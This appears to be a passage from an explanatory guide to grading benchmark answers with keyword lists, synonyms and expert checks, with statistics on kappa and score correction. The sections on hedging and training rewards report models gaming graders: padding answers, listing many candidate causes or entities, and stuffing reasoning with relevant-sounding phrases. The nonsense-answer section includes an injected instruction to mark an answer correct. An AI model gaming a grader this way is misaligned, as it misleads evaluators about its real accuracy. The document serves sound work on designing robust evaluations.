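| Singular and plural | "risk factor" and "risk factors" | yes |
| Abbreviation | "RCT" and "randomized controlled trial" | yes |
| Same thing, different term | "Alzheimer's disease" and "Alzheimer pathology" | yes |
| Broader and narrower | "mental health" and "depression" | no |
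| Different level of abstraction | "hypertension" and "blood pressure control" | no |
| Loosely related | "public health" and "disease prevention" | no |

Under these rules, the keywords from each pair of tools overlapped by 68–78%. Labenbacher and colleagues don't report the overlap under stricter or looser rules, so we can't tell from their study how much the choice of rules affected it. It also isn't always clear which terms should match. In the accepted Alzheimer's pair, for example, "pathology" can refer to changes in the brain rather than the illness as a whole.

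Model judges can follow similar rules. The grading prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026) includes a list of accepted names. The judge may also accept abbreviations and equivalent names, but not related things, partial overlaps, or broader or narrower answers.

A ban on narrower terms can be too strict for a keyword list. If the faulty checkout release was version 4.2, an answer that names version 4.2 is more precise than the key and should get the hit. "Version 4.1" is also narrower than *release* but names the wrong one. The expert can settle such cases by writing synonyms for each question separately. To test a proposed synonym, the expert can put it into the reference answer and check whether the sentence still states the right fact. "The 01:50 deployment leaked connections" passes. "The 01:50 release leaked connections until the database connections were exhausted" also passes, but a phrase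 that fits the right answer can still appear in many wrong ones, so the expert should also try each synonym on a few plausible wrong answers, such as E.

Some benchmarks need hardly any synonyms. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, give models logic puzzles about people whose clothes, locations and habits keep changing. Each puzzle asks for one final value, such as the colour of someone's socks, and the model has to state it in a single closing sentence. The list of synonyms covers only six values:

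- *reaggea* (the benchmark's own misspelling) also accepts "reggae".
- *sci-fi* also accepts "science fiction", with or without a hyphen.
- *camp* also accepts "campground".
- *potatoes* also accepts "potato".
- *market* also accepts "marketplace".
- *livingroom* also accepts "living room".

The program looks for every other value exactly as written. The entries for "campground" and "marketplace" appear unnecessary. The program only requires a match to start at the beginning of a word, so *camp* already matches "campground". A separate check stops "non-fiction" from passing when the answer is *fiction*.

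Such a short list works because the puzzle contains the words needed to answer it. The program labels an answer "other" if it finds neither the right value nor a recognizable wrong one, so most unlisted wordings would get that label. None of DeepSeek-R1-0528's 1,400 answers did. A question about the cause of an outage can't include the words needed to answer it without giving away the answer.

### Aliases in question answering

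Question-answering benchmarks have long used aliases to avoid rejecting "Tim Cook" when the key says "Timothy Donald Cook". Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, measured the effect on three datasets. They took aliases from Freebase, a database of people, places and other things, and used an existing set of Wikipedia aliases for TriviaQA. An answer counted as correct only if all of it matched an accepted name, apart from minor formatting.

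| Dataset | Accepted answers per question | Score without aliases | Score with aliases | New passes judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.00 → 14.03 | 49.9% | 54.7% | 50 of 50 |
| Natural Questions | 1.74 → 13.04 | 34.9% | 36.4% | 48 of 50 |
| SQuAD | 1.00 → 5.60 | 18.9% | 19.6% | 47 of 50 |

TriviaQA gained the most because 93% of its answers are names of things. The last column comes from a manual check of answers that failed without the aliases and passed with them. Of the five exceptions, two were wrong, two were debatable and one came from a faulty question. In one debatable case, the model named the band Rufus as the performer of a song, while the key listed "Rufus and Chaka Khan". Si and colleagues point out that higher scores alone would prove nothing, because a key that listed every possible string would give every system a perfect score.

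The aliases caused many more errors when Si and colleagues searched for them inside longer texts. To find extra training examples, they looked for Wikipedia passages that contained an alias but not the original answer. Of 50 such passages per dataset, 16 were wrong for SQuAD, 6 for TriviaQA and 1 for Natural Questions. One question asked which city a torch relay started in, and the list included "France" as an alias of "Paris". For a question whose answer was 3, the alias "III" matched the name of a plant classification, "APG III". When a question asked for Everton football club's nickname, the search accepted the club's ordinary name.

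A keyword grader is closer to this second test, because it searches for each synonym anywhere in a long answer. Near-perfect results from whole-answer matching are therefore not evidence that the same aliases are safe in a keyword search. The 32% error rate on SQuAD doesn't carry over directly to agents' answers, though, because it was measured on Wikipedia passages.

*CLEV* (2025) found a similar pattern with whole-answer matching. Wrongly accepted answers never exceeded 0.7%. Correctly accepted answers made up 62–74% on TriviaQA, which has several accepted names per question, but only 23–34% on HotpotQA, which has one. Aliases probably explain only part of that gap, because a measure that compares meaning, and so depends less on exact names, also accepted far fewer correct answers on HotpotQA (36–50%) than on TriviaQA (81–92%). This suggests that the HotpotQA questions were harder.

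Names also change after an expert has written the answer key. Freebase lists five other names for Sun Life Stadium, including Joe Robbie Stadium and Land Shark Stadium. *CFMatch* (2024), a program for judging whether two answers are equivalent, can look up aliases in Wikidata, a public database that volunteers keep updating. This step is optional because it uses more computing resources. A benchmark that uses it should save the aliases with the results, because later edits to Wikidata could turn a failing answer into a passing one.

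### When synonyms come from one system's answers

B passes under the stricter checkout list only because the expert copied "none were left" and "never gave back" from B. Another agent might give answer F, "The latest version held on to every connection it opened until it could open no more." F is just as correct as B, but its coverage is 0/4. If B's agent took part in the pilot and F's didn't, the list favours B's agent.

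A synonym list can have a large effect on how agents rank. Suppose agents X and Y each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader rejects 20 of each agent's correct answers because of their wording. Both score 40%, ignoring false accepts. The designer reads X's rejected answers and adds their wordings to the list. The grader then accepts 15 more of X's answers but only 5 more of Y's, because the two agents phrase things differently. X now scores 55% and Y 45%, although they are equally accurate.

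A designer who reads only rejected answers also misses the wrong answers that loose synonyms let through, so revisions to the synonym list can raise scores but never lower them.

TREC is a long-running series of tests for search and question-answering systems. Different systems seldom return exactly the same text, so its organizers published answer patterns, templates that each match several wordings. TREC's *Question Answering Collections* page calls them a "partial solution". The patterns came from the answers of systems that had taken part, and *Evaluation of resources for question answering evaluation* concluded that this made the patterns unfair and unreliable for later experiments.

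BioASQ, an annual contest in biomedical question answering, reduces the bias by having experts read every entrant's answers. After the organizers publish preliminary scores, the experts assess the answers and add missing synonyms and other valid answers to the key before the final scores come out (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, 2026). *Overview of BioASQ 2025* (2025) warns that the preliminary scores probably understate the best systems on questions that ask for names or lists, because the key may lack synonyms they used. This treats the entrants more equally, but a system tested a year later is still graded against a list built from other systems' wordings.

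Earlier BioASQ contests let each system submit synonyms with its answer, so a system could also submit a second guess as a synonym. *Neural Question Answering at BioASQ 5B* (2017) reports that the organizers stopped allowing systems to submit synonyms in 2017.

The same bias can arise before grading starts if one of the tested models writes the list. Labenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have benefited in their study because ChatGPT 4 wrote the search keywords. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues left GPT-4o out of their comparison because it was grading the other models.

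A designer can limit the bias by collecting pilot answers from several unrelated systems and hiding which system wrote each one. The reviewer should read passing answers as well as failing ones, and approve a new synonym only if it fits the written rule and doesn't let known wrong answers pass. The designer should then rescore every system with the same final list and report scores from before and after the additions.

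Leaving out one system at a time directly measures the remaining bias. The designer builds the list from all the other pilot systems, scores the omitted system, then adds the synonyms found in its answers and scores it again. If the omitted system's score typically rises by 6 points, a new system could be at a disadvantage of about 6 points, so a pilot system's 3-point lead over it is weak evidence that the pilot system is better.

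## Long answers, hedging and training on the score

An agent that can't work out why the checkout service failed can still pass by naming every cause it can think of. Answer G does this: "It could have been a full disk, a network timeout, a bad release, an exhausted connection pool or leaked memory." The table shows how its coverage grows with each cause it names. On the stricter list, *leaked* replaces *timeout*, and an answer must contain both *leaked* and *exhausted*.

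| Cause added | Original list | Stricter list |
|---|---|---|
| a full disk | 0/4, fails | 0/4, fails |
| a network timeout | 1/4, fails | 0/4, fails |
| a bad release | 2/4, passes | 1/4, fails |
| an exhausted connection pool | 4/4, passes | 3/4, fails |
| leaked memory | 4/4, passes | 4/4, passes |

G does not identify a single cause, and leaked memory is unrelated to leaked connections. It still passes because extra sentences can add keyword matches but never remove them.

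Suppose each sentence of a wrong answer has a 10% chance of containing each of four keywords, independently of the rest. If an answer needs at least two of the four keywords to pass, a one-sentence answer passes 5% of the time, a five-sentence answer 54% and a ten-sentence answer 87%.

### Coverage and answer length

Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchQA*, measured how coverage changes when systems can write as much as they like. Their benchmark has 21,400 research questions, each with a rubric of up to eight items drawn mostly from survey articles. A model judge rates how fully an answer covers each item on a scale from 0 to 4, and coverage is the average rating as a percentage of the maximum. The standard prompt asks for about 250 words. On 225 of the questions, the researchers also ran seven systems without this guidance. These are five of them:

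| System | Words, with guidance | Words, without | Coverage, with guidance | Coverage, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet with retrieval | 239 | 300 | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 269 | 241 | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with web search | 330 | 483 | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 268 | 595 | 72.2% | 78.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 267 | 1,431 | 76.2% | 85.3% |

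Removing the guidance increased Sonar's lead over Gemini from 6.3 points to 17.8. Coverage rose with length up to about 2,000 words, far beyond the 289 words that experts averaged on similar topics in an earlier benchmark.

Some of this gain is probably deserved, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. But length didn't guarantee coverage. On the full test set, OpenScholar-8B averaged 500 words despite the guidance and had the second-lowest coverage of 18 systems. These ratings came from a judge that read the answers. A keyword program checks only whether a word appears, so it probably rewards length more.

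### Hedging by search agents

Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepSearchQA* that search agents sometimes submit many low-confidence answers, which raises their chance of including the right ones. The benchmark has 900 questions, and many ask for a complete list, such as every country that meets certain conditions. A model judge matches the submitted items to the correct ones, and the main score is F1. If an agent submits all four correct items plus four wrong ones, recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. On a question with a single answer, a response with any extra candidate fails. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra or Sydney" fails, although a keyword search for "Canberra" would pass it.

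The benchmark also reports how often an agent finds every correct item but adds at least one wrong one. The Gemini Deep Research Agent did this on 10.3% of questions and was fully correct on 66.1%. Scored only on recall, it would get full marks on both groups, which make up 76.4% of questions. Across the ten systems tested, 10–21% of the answers that contained every correct item also contained a wrong one.

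Gupta and colleagues call this hedging, but some of it may be error. An agent may list Pluto among the planets because it wrongly classifies Pluto as one. The figure also leaves out agents that hedged and still missed a correct item.

A model's answers can get longer without more guessing. In *SanSi* (2026), training lengthened a model's answers from 2.6 words to as many as 5.5 by adding details such as the year in "Dr. Socrates (1935)". Exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6% in the most extreme case, while the share of answers judged correct stayed at about 37%. At most 0.7% of answers were hedged. A harsh length penalty would mark down these harmless additions.

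### When the score becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. A flaw in the grader affects a benchmark result only when an answer happens to trigger it, but training with that grader makes the model trigger the flaw more often. Researchers call this reward hacking.

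*R1-Searcher* (2025) tried rewarding any answer that contained the reference, in effect a keyword list with one entry. The model often wrote long responses that included the right answer among irrelevant material. *ZeroSearch* (2025) also reported excessively long answers under a reward it calls exact match, and switched to F1. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names people's emotions learned to produce long lists of emotion words. Synonyms didn't affect its score, so extra words weren't penalized and gave it more chances to match.

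Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, rewarded a search agent for the share of the reference's words in its answer, then added a length penalty to stop it from padding. If the answer has length *L* and the reference has length *R*, the reward is

recall − 0.2 × min(max(log₂(*L*/(8*R*)), 0), 4).

An answer can be eight times as long as the reference without penalty, and each further doubling adds 0.2 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 0.8. If the reference is a two-word name, the agent can list eight such names without penalty. Wu and colleagues still saw agents listing candidates under this penalty, and a model judge worked much better as the reward.

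Keywords can still make a useful reward. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract key points from reference answers and keywords for each point. A program then lists the keywords, including repeats, in the order they appear in the reference and in the new answer. The score is the length of the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both lists, divided by the length of the longer list. If the reference uses four keywords once each, using the same sequence twice lowers an answer's score from 1 to 4/8. Half of the total reward comes from separate checks of style, including length.

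A small Qwen model trained with this reward averaged 31.1 on five benchmarks of open-ended tasks, compared with 28.8 with a learned reward model and 23.8 with BLEU. These benchmarks used other graders, so the gain wasn't just a higher keyword count. But the formula penalizes correct answers that give the facts in a different order, and false statements that contain no keywords don't affect the score.

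### Rewarding entities in wrong answers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, gave failed searches partial credit for matched names. Programs generated their training questions by building each puzzle around a set of entities, such as people, places and events. Ordinary training gives a wrong answer a score of zero, whether the agent found most of these entities or none.

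Their method, E-GRPO, has the agent attempt each question eight times. For attempt *i*, let γ_i be the share of the question's entities that appear in the agent's written reasoning, and γ_max the highest share in any of the eight attempts. The reward is

- 1 if the final answer is correct,
- α × γ_i/γ_max if it is wrong, with α = 0.3 (and zero if γ_max is zero),
- 0 if the attempt breaks the required format or runs too long.

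A model judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The program searches only the agent's reasoning for entities, because a name in a retrieved web page doesn't show that the agent noticed it.

One question asks for a naval officer who led a polar expedition and later proposed an international scientific project. Its entities are the ship *Tegetthoff*, the International Polar Year and the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal. An agent trained without the entity bonus wrongly chose Julius von Payer over Karl Weyprecht, but its reasoning contained two of the three entities. If another attempt had contained all three, this attempt would have earned 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 under E-GRPO.

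#### Evidence and results

Before designing the reward, Zhao and colleagues ran an existing agent eight times per question and compared its correct and wrong attempts. Correct attempts matched more entities on average than wrong ones on 1,939 questions and fewer on 487.

They then trained agents with and without the entity bonus. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first attempt.

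| Agent and test | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, trained on a local copy of Wikipedia, average of seven question sets | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| 7B, trained for web search, GAIA | 33.0 | 36.9 |
| 7B, trained for web search, BrowseComp | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 30B, trained for web search, GAIA | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| 30B, trained for web search, BrowseComp | 12.3 | 12.9 |

The gains for the 30B agent are small. The GAIA subset has 103 questions, so 0.9 points is about one question. The 30B agent also used fewer tool calls during training with the bonus. Accepting five to ten alternative wordings for each entity raised its scores by at most 0.7 points.

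#### Why the correlation may weaken

Before training, an agent usually mentions an entity because its search led there, so a mention is reasonable evidence of progress. Once mentions are rewarded, the agent can also earn the reward by listing plausible names, and wrong attempts will start to contain more entities. The four-to-one ratio came from an agent without this incentive, so it can't show how reliable the signal would be during training.

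The polar example contains a match of this kind. The agent mentioned the Founder's Medal only as one of two medals Payer might have received, but an exact search still counts it.

Zhao and colleagues saw reward hacking when they tried a language model as the entity matcher. The agent padded its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases, and the matcher credited it with entities the agent hadn't named. They switched to exact matching, which requires the actual name. Setting α to 0.3 also caps the reward for a wrong answer at 0.3, so a correct answer always gets a higher reward. Raising α to 0.5 lowered scores on most of the benchmarks.

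Accuracy and entity matches rose together during training, so entity matching remained a useful training signal in these runs. But the runs were short, with about 1,000 questions and at most 120 steps. A plain keyword reward would be riskier because it doesn't separately check whether the answer is correct.

### Nonsense answers and student tests

Researchers in educational testing have studied similar tricks for years. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, generated 25,000 nonsense answers to ten school test questions. These included random letters, correct answers with the words shuffled, and lists of relevant nouns, such as "panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python America". An older statistical scorer gave zero to about 77% of the nonsense answers, and a neural network gave zero to only 53%. On one question, the statistical scorer accepted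 more than 90% of the random-letter answers, partly because it had learned to reward letter pairs such as "kg".

A keyword grader would reject almost all random letters but accept many of the noun lists. It would also pass most shuffled correct answers, except where shuffling broke up required phrases.

In *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*, Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024) repeated the attacks in English, German, French and Spanish with a statistical scorer. Results varied greatly by question. Trained on 300 English answers per question, the scorer rejected every random string of ordinary words on one question and accepted every one on another. A designer therefore has to test each question separately, because an average can hide a question on which the scorer accepts random words.

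#### Listing several diagnoses

*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that hedging was the most effective way to trick a scorer that compares a medical student's answer with answers people have already marked. The scorer had an F1 of 0.98 on real answers but accepted 43.5% of answers that combined a correct diagnosis with plausible wrong ones. The exam's rules count such answers as wrong.

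| Type of answer | Accepted before extra training | Accepted after | Accepted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 3% |
| Correct and incorrect diagnoses together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 1% |

The extra training used examples of all three tricks. When the researchers left one trick out of training, the scorer accepted 4.0–6.7% of the answers that used it. GPT-4 handled mixed diagnoses best but was worse at rejecting copied words. Its results come from only 100 answers of each type.

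#### Newer model graders

Padding works less well on recent graders. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scorer built on GPT-5-series models, which grades students' responses to workplace and study dilemmas from 1 to 5. Pasting in a second copy of the response lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. Adding a restatement of the scenario lengthened responses by 77% but left the score almost unchanged, at 3.12. A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised it to 3.28. Walsh and Ivan work for the testing company that built the scorer, and they didn't test answers that list several incompatible solutions.

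In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) replaced students' science answers with fixed text such as "I don't know" or an instruction to mark the answer correct. Qwen 2.5-72B rejected more than 90% of these. In some failures, the student's answer was just the word "solution", and the model filled in the reasoning from the reference answer and gave credit for it, a mistake that a keyword program can't make.

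### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy stops every kind of padding, and some also penalize good answers.

| Remedy | What it stops | What can still pass | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Pasted logs and very long reports | Short lists such as G | Loses correct detail |
| Precision term | Long lists of wrong items | A few extra guesses, if the threshold is low | May penalize true additions and paraphrases |
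| Penalty for contradictions | False claims beside true ones | Hedges that assert nothing | Needs a person or model judge |
| Grading only a marked final answer | Keywords in logs and working notes | A hedge in the final answer | Formatting mistakes can fail correct answers |

**Length limits** are the simplest option. A designer can cut off the answer at a fixed point or reduce its score gradually, as the Japanese judge-free benchmark does. *WebSeer* (2025) applies no penalty up to a set length, then increases the penalty steadily up to a hard limit. It also reduces the reward each time the agent submits another answer, which discourages repeated guessing. But G has only 20 words, and cutting it to 16, the length of the correct answer A, still leaves three of the four original keywords.

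**Precision terms** work well when the answer is a list of names, because a grader can count the wrong ones. Prose is harder to divide into countable items. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes the share of content words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of supporting evidence. On the checkout question, that would penalize most of the words in B, which is correct but worded differently. Counting causes instead of words is fairer, but someone has to identify the causes first. Only two of G's five causes belong to the true explanation, so its precision is at most 0.4.

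**Penalties for contradictions**, as in *SLR-Eval*, address false claims directly but rely on model judges to find them. A program could instead subtract a point for each phrase in the answer that matches a list of wrong causes, such as "network fault", but it would then penalize a careful answer that says "we ruled out a network fault".

**A marked final answer** lets the agent write a full report while the program grades only the marked part. This would defeat the trivial tau-bench agent that outputs all its data, if the marked part is short. It won't stop G unless the question also asks for a single explanation.

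For the checkout question, the instruction could be "End with one sentence that begins 'Root cause:' and gives a single explanation." A program can extract that sentence and count its keywords. A person or model judge then needs to check only the sentences that pass the keyword count, and fail any that offer alternative explanations. Answer A would pass this check because the release, the leak and the exhausted pool form one chain of events. If an outage had several independent causes, the question should ask for a list, and the grader should score it with F1.

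## Checking the grader against human judgement

A designer can find out how often a keyword grader is wrong by having experts grade some of the same answers:

1. Draw a sample of answers from every system under test, with extra ones near the threshold.
2. Have at least two experts grade each answer without seeing the program's verdict.
3. Measure how well the experts agree with each other, then have them settle their differences.
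4. Count false accepts and false rejects, separately for each system.
5. Report both error rates and kappa, each with an interval for how far it could be off by chance.

### Which answers to grade

A random sample gives unbiased error rates, but experts spend much of their time on easy cases. They find more errors for the same effort if the sample includes extra answers near the threshold. *A Corpus of Gherkin Step Text from 347 GitHub Repositories* (2026), which compares sentences from software tests, uses this approach. Its 1,020 labelled pairs consist of 170 from each of six similarity bands, although nearly all pairs in the full collection are unrelated.

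A sample with many borderline cases makes the grader look worse than it is. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a human and an automated grader had a kappa of 0.805 on a random sample of about 100 answers. Adding deliberately chosen borderline answers lowered it to 0.657. Kappa between two human graders also fell, from 0.790 to 0.630, so these answers were hard for people too.

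Weighting corrects for this. Suppose experts check a sample of the 200 answers tabulated earlier, each of which is graded on four keywords and needs two hits to pass. They read every answer with one or two hits, and ten each from the groups with zero, three and four hits.

| Hits | All answers | Answers the experts read | Correct among those read | Estimated correct in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
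| 0 | 40 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 45 | 10 | 8 | 36 |
| 4 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Total | 200 | 110 | 48 | 104 |

The ten answers with three hits represent 45 answers, so the eight correct ones count as 36. The program agrees with the experts on 68 of the 110 answers they read (62%), but on an estimated 148 of all 200 (74%). The weighted estimate of true accuracy is 52%, compared with a keyword score of 65%.

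Weighting the sample can change a study's main result. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) compared two sets of answers to 179 questions. On the 22 questions that all its experts graded, one set covered 24.9 points more of the expected content. But the sample over-represented questions on which a model judge's scores had already shown a large gap. Weighting to correct for this lowered the estimate to 15.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 33.0.

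### Grading blind

The experts need a written rule for doubtful cases before they start. In the BM25 study, five answers to the same question reported finding nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. The automated grader passed all five, but without a rule, people can reasonably disagree about such answers.

Experts who can see the program's verdict may be swayed by it. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), an author labelled 120 answers by whether they stated a true or a false value, and disagreed with a string-matching rule on 44. The author then reviewed those 44 with the rule's verdicts visible, and agreement across all 120 rose from 63% to 84%. Much of the rise came from correcting real mistakes, since the author had mislabelled 24 answers that read "unknown". A second person, grading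 blind, agreed with the rule on 81%, which is the safer figure to report. The rule never wrongly labelled an answer as stating the false value, but it missed 10 of the 34 that did, including some that wrote a fifth as "20 percent".

Agreement between experts limits, in practice, how well any grader can appear to do. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers checked 200 verdicts on individual criteria and agreed with a kappa of 0.820. A model judge's kappa was 0.690 with one reviewer and 0.640 with the other. If the reviewers had agreed on only half of the cases, the same judge might have looked as good as a person. In the Redpine study, kappa averaged 0.48 between two experts and 0.59 between an expert and the best judge. Those experts disagreed too much to be a good standard, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge was better than they were.

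The experts should keep their original grades on file when they discuss disagreements, so that the original grades can be used to measure how much they agreed and the final grades to measure the program's errors.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Suppose experts grade 100 answers from a hard benchmark and find only ten correct.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
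| Program passes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Program fails | 6 | 86 | 92 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The program and the experts agree on 4 + 86 = 90 answers, so observed agreement is 0.90. By chance, both would say "correct" in 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008 of cases and "wrong" in 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.828, which makes chance agreement 0.836. Kappa is therefore

(0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39.

The program failed six of the ten correct answers, and half of the answers it passed were wrong. If half of the answers had been correct and the program had wrongly passed five and wrongly failed five, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

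According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this effect becomes noticeable when one verdict applies to more than about 60% of cases. In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), a person and a GPT-5 judge gave 85% of answers the same score for correctness, but most scores were near the top of the scale and kappa was only 0.30.

Both works also report AC1, a measure that changes less when one verdict dominates. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the average share of "correct" verdicts from the two graders. In the example, *s* is 0.09 and AC1 is 0.88. But AC1 can't replace the table of errors, because a program that marked every answer wrong would get 0.89, slightly more than the example's program, which found four of the ten correct answers. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise found AC1 very close to raw agreement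 when the graders agreed on only one of the two verdicts.

Small samples make kappa imprecise. With only ten correct answers in the example, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Larger samples narrow the interval. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.435 for 256 verdicts on a chemistry question, with an interval from 0.318 to 0.544.

Even a high kappa doesn't show whether the grader's errors raise or lower the score. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), reviewers checked 1,800 automatic grades and agreed with 96.4% of them, for a kappa of 0.93. The automatic score was 3.2 points too high, at 47.3% instead of 44.1%. About 60 of the 64 disagreements must have been false accepts, with few false rejects to offset them.

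### How errors distort a score

Let the correct-pass rate be the share of correct answers that pass. Then, on average,

reported score = true accuracy × correct-pass rate + (1 − true accuracy) × false-accept rate.

The table applies this to the illustrative rates from earlier sections, for four keywords and a 50% threshold.

| Grader | Correct-pass rate | False-accept rate | Reported if truth is 40% | Reported if truth is 60% | Gap |
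|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| No synonyms | 92% | 35% | 58% | 69% | 11 points |
| Two synonyms per keyword | 99% | 58% | 74% | 83% | 8 points |

The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by Youden's *J*, which is the correct-pass rate minus the false-accept rate. *J* is 0.57 without synonyms and 0.41 with them. At a *J* of 0.41, a benchmark needs about six times as many questions to detect the same true gap as it would with a perfect grader, because the number needed grows roughly with 1/*J*².

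The formula also gives the accuracy at which false accepts and false rejects cancel out:

false-accept rate / (false-accept rate + false-reject rate).

The grader without synonyms overstates the accuracy of agents that are less than 0.35/(0.35 + 0.08) = 81% accurate and understates the accuracy of agents above that level. A designer who checks it only on weak agents may therefore wrongly conclude that it is lenient with all agents.

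A strict grader usually understates an agent's accuracy. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, gives the full table comparing a model judge with human judges. People judged 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct, while the model judge reported 62.1%. The model judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. Dividing the first figure by the 72.0% that people judged correct gives a false-reject rate of 15%, and dividing the second by the remaining 28.0% gives a false-accept rate of 3%. The formula uses these two rates rather than the shares of all answers.

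### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (reported score − false-accept rate) / (correct-pass rate − false-accept rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests. These tests have the same problem, because a test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones gives the wrong share of sick people.

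Suppose experts grade a random sample of 200 answers and find 80 correct. The program passes 74 of the 80 correct answers (92.5%) and 42 of the 120 wrong ones (35%). It also passes 58% of 1,000 other answers from the same system. The corrected score for those 1,000 answers is (0.58 − 0.35)/(0.925 − 0.35) = 40%.

The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for it. Write *p* for the reported score, *a* for the corrected score, *c* for the correct-pass rate and *f* for the false-accept rate. If the program scored *n* answers, and the labelled sample has *m*₁ correct answers and *m*₀ wrong ones, the variance of *a* is approximately

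[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *a*² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁] / (*c* − *f*)².

A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. The table leaves out the small adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for small samples.

| Estimate of accuracy | Value | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw keyword score | 58% | ±3 points |
| Corrected keyword score | 40% | ±11 points |
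| Experts' verdicts on the 200 answers alone | 40% | ±7 points |
| Experts' verdicts and keyword score combined | 40% | ±6 points |

The raw score has the narrowest margin of error but is 18 points too high. The corrected score is right in this example, but its margin is wider than it would be using the experts' verdicts alone. A grader with a *J* below 0.6 adds little once people have read 200 answers from the same system.

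The last row uses a method called prediction-powered inference. It starts with the experts' result on the sample and adjusts it if the program's pass rate is different on the other answers:

combined estimate = experts' accuracy on sample + λ × (program's pass rate on other answers − program's pass rate on sample).

λ sets how much weight the program gets. In this example, a λ of about 0.5 gives the narrowest margin. If the program passed 62% of the sample but 58% of the other answers, the sample would probably be a little easier than the rest, and the method would lower the estimate by about 2 points. With a better grader, λ would be higher and the gain in precision larger.

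More labels narrow all of these margins except the first. Labelling wrong answers narrows the corrected score's margin most here, because *f* is less certain than *c* and most answers are wrong. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot with about ten answers of each type to decide how to divide the rest of the labelling.

Different agents' answers to the same question tend to fail for the same reason, as the five similar answers in the BM25 study did. Treating them as independent makes the margins of error too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faces a similar problem in estimating how often reviewers of scientific papers make the same point. It used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of comments and corrected the results using 164 pairs with known labels. To get an interval, it repeated the calculation 10,000 times, resampling the papers and varying the error rates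 each time. The designer of a keyword benchmark would resample whole questions, keeping all the answers to each question together.

### When error rates differ between systems

If a grader has the same error rates for every system and *J* is above zero, the reported scores stay in the right order on average. Different error rates can reverse the order. Suppose agent X is right 60% of the time and writes tersely, so the grader passes 70% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Agent Y is right 50% of the time and writes at length, and the grader passes 94% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. X scores 50% and Y scores 72%.

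Applying the same correction to both agents increases Y's false lead. With the earlier rates of 92% and 35%, X's corrected score is 26% and Y's is 65%, so the lead grows from 22 points to 39. Dividing by *J* magnifies the whole gap, including the part that comes from the grader.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real-data example of a model judge ranking two models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the judge scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

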